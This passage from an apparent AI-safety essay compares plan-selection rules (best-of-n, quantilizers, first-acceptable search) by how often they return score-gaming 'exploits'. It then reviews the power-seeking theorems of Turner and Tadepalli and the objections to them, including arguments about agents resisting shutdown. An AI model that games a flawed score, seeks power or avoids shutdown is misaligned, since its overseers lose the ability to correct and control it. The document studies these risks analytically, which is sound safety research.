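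Under the other score, the worthless output that makes up half of all draws ranks highest. Best-of-n then gets worse as n grows, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns only that output. No choice of q improves on a single draw by more than about 0.001.

### Amplification and KL divergence

Amplification and KL divergence rank the rules differently.

| Rule | Highest amplification | KL divergence | Average number of draws |
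|---|---|---|---|
| First-acceptable | 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 100 |

The best-of-n figures come from the formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, and they are exact here because no scores tie. The quantilizers' draw counts assume the designer already knows the cutoff score.

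When both rules have the same maximum amplification, the quantilizer gets a better average score than best-of-n but has a larger KL divergence. At a maximum of 100, the quantilizer amplifies every plan it can return by a factor of 100. Best-of-100 returns a plan from the top 1% of proposals only 63% of the time. Otherwise it returns a lower-scoring plan, which it amplifies less.

The two rules can also be matched on average score. A quantilizer with q = 0.0198 averages 0.990, the same as best-of-100. Its KL divergence is still larger, at 3.92 against 3.62, but it amplifies no plan more than 50.5 times. If exploits are at the very top, the quantilizer returns one 5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100. Best-of-100 is safer only if exploits are between about the 98th and 99.3rd percentiles, where the quantilizer amplifies plans more.

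KL divergence is a poor guide to risk when exploits are rare. A rule with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 could return exploits 62% of the time if it put all of its extra probability on them. First-acceptable search has a KL divergence of 0.69 and returns exploits 0.2% of the time, but a different rule with the same divergence could return them 16% of the time. Wahi also gives an example in which the rule with the smaller divergence is more exploitable. Three outputs are equally likely, and the score overrates only one of them. A small shift towards that output raises its chance from 33% to 40% with a divergence of only 0.013, while a large shift away from it makes it rarer but has a divergence of 0.280.

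With evenly spread scores, best-of-100 has almost the lowest KL divergence possible for its average score. With other score distributions, best-of-n can do worse. In an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n stays well short of the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n gets close to that trade-off with fewer draws, because the designer can also adjust how strongly the scores influence the choice.

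### What an exploit costs and what a better plan is worth

A designer choosing between the rules has to weigh the harm from exploits against the benefit of better plans. Suppose an honest plan's true value equals its score, with the best honest plan worth 1 and the worst worth 0, the same as returning nothing. Let c be how much less an exploit is worth than an honest plan with the same score. An exploit at the top of the ranking is worthless if c = 1 and harmful if c is larger. A rule's expected value is then its average score minus c times its chance of returning an exploit.

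If exploits are at the top, the expected values are:

| Rule | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 | c = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no test | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| First-acceptable | 0.75 | 0.73 | **0.55** | 0.15 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −2.08 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | **0.94** | **0.85** | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.89 | 0.04 | −8.53 | −27.57 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.01 | −9.01 | −29.01 |

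The stricter quantilizer is best only when c is below 0.5, which means that even the exploits are worth more than half as much as the best honest plan. The looser quantilizer is best between 0.5 and 25, and first-acceptable search is best between 25 and 250. Above 250, a single unchecked draw is better, because the test doubles the share of exploits and that damage outweighs the benefit of rejecting the worse half of plans. Above 500, the system should return nothing.

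If exploits barely pass or are spread evenly, the stricter quantilizer is the best rule in the table until c is so large that no rule is worth using. A fixed order that starts with the highest score would do slightly better, with an expected value of 1 when exploits barely pass, but its expected value is 1 − c if exploits are at the top.

Best-of-100 does best when exploits score just high enough to fall in the stricter quantilizer's top 1%. If they lie between the 99.0th and 99.1st percentiles, best-of-100 returns one 3.9% of the time, compared with 10% for the stricter quantilizer. With c = 1, best-of-100 has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the looser quantilizer and 0.90 for the stricter one.

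A designer who can choose any q can do better than the two settings in the table. With exploits at the top and a cost of k for each draw, a quantilizer's expected value is

1 − q/2 − (0.001c + k)/q,

which is highest at q = √(2(0.001c + k)), as long as this is between 0.001 and 1. With c = 10 and free draws, exploits cost 0.01 per proposal on average, the same as the hidden cost in the earlier quantilizer example, so the best q is again about 0.14, with an expected value of 0.86. The best fixed n for best-of-n is 9, which gives 0.81. In general, no rule that always gives higher-scoring plans at least as much amplification as lower-scoring ones can beat the quantilizer here. Such a rule amplifies the exploits at the top at least as much as any other plan, and a quantilizer gets the highest average score for a given limit on amplification.

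These results assume that each increase in score is a real improvement. If true value rises only half as fast as the score, every value of c at which one random rule overtakes another is halved. On a task where all honest plans that pass are equally good, choosing a higher-scoring one of them gains nothing. First-acceptable search is then better than the selective rules if exploits are at the top of the score range, and it uses fewer draws.

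The designer usually doesn't know where the exploits are. Suppose c = 100 and the exploits are either at the top or just above the pass mark. First-acceptable search has an expected value of 0.55 in both cases. The stricter quantilizer's expected value is 0.995 if the exploits barely pass and −9 if they are at the top, so it is better than first-acceptable search only if the chance that they are at the top is below about 4.5%. The looser quantilizer is better than first-acceptable search only if that chance is below 40%.

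### Options that lead to power

All of these rules share a weakness. They tend to make a system seek power if most of the available outcomes require it to gain or keep power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, proves this for maximising, satisficing, best-of-k and quantilization. Seeking power here means moving to positions from which an agent can reach many different outcomes, for example by staying alive.

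One example uses the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser stays alive in the four where a fruit has the highest utility. A satisficer that picks uniformly among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to stay alive in two of the six. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass, so it is equally likely to die or stay alive.

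The general result compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of it. Here a copy is a set of outcomes that becomes A when some of the outcomes swap labels. The argument then works by counting:

1. Take any utility function that makes the rule favour A.
2. Swap the utilities of A's outcomes with those of one of the copies in B. The rule now favours B.
3. The n copies give n such swaps, and the resulting utility functions are all different, even when step 1 starts from different functions.
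4. Among all the rearrangements of a utility function, at least n times as many therefore favour B as favour A.

The key property, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, is that a designer can redirect the rule by changing the utility function. A rule that minimises utility is also retargetable, but a rule that picks the same outcome whatever the utilities is not.

The theorem assumes that the available outcomes stay the same after each swap and that the agent is capable of reaching the outcomes in B. For example, DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its rewards could not redirect it to other rooms. For satisficing, best-of-k and quantilization, the proof also assumes that every option is equally likely to be drawn.

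That last assumption matters a lot when a model proposes some plans far more often than others. Suppose one modest plan makes up 98% of proposals and two power-seeking plans make up 1% each. The utilities are again 10, 5 and 0, and the pass mark is 3. The table shows the chance of returning a power-seeking plan.

| Rule | Modest plan is best | Modest plan is second | Modest plan is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
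| First-acceptable, no attempt limit | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Best-of-10 | almost 0 | 10% | 18% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Best-of-100 | almost 0 | 63% | 87% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-10 and the looser quantilizer favour the modest plan under every assignment of utilities. The stricter rules favour power-seeking plans in two thirds of the assignments, as a maximiser would. First-acceptable search favours them only when the modest plan fails the test, because it then keeps drawing until another plan passes. With a limit of ten draws, it would return a power-seeking plan 18% of the time in that case and otherwise return nothing.

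Philosophers have also questioned what the counting argument shows about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises an earlier version of the theorem (Turner et al., 2021) and expects many of the objections to apply to its successors. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the reverse values and robbed her instead. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements of the person's values that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that a system trained to learn human values is similar, because most rearrangements of its goals could not easily have come about.

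In his other main objection, Thorstad replaces the single "shut down" outcome with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and counting states doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown either. Thorstad adds that the claim that agents would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

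In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices those desires would favour. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but points out that keeping options open is not the same as acquiring resources or power. An ability may be useful without being worth what it takes to get it, just as most people would find a billion dollars useful but don't try to become billionaires.

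*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney notes that the earlier theorems depend on narrow assumptions, such as an agent that adds up rewards over time. This criticism applies less to the 2022 theorem, which allows any utility function over outcomes. Using a more general model of decisions, Tarsney concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, so it has little bearing on a choice between two patches for a date library and more on an AI that can acquire money, computers or control over other systems.
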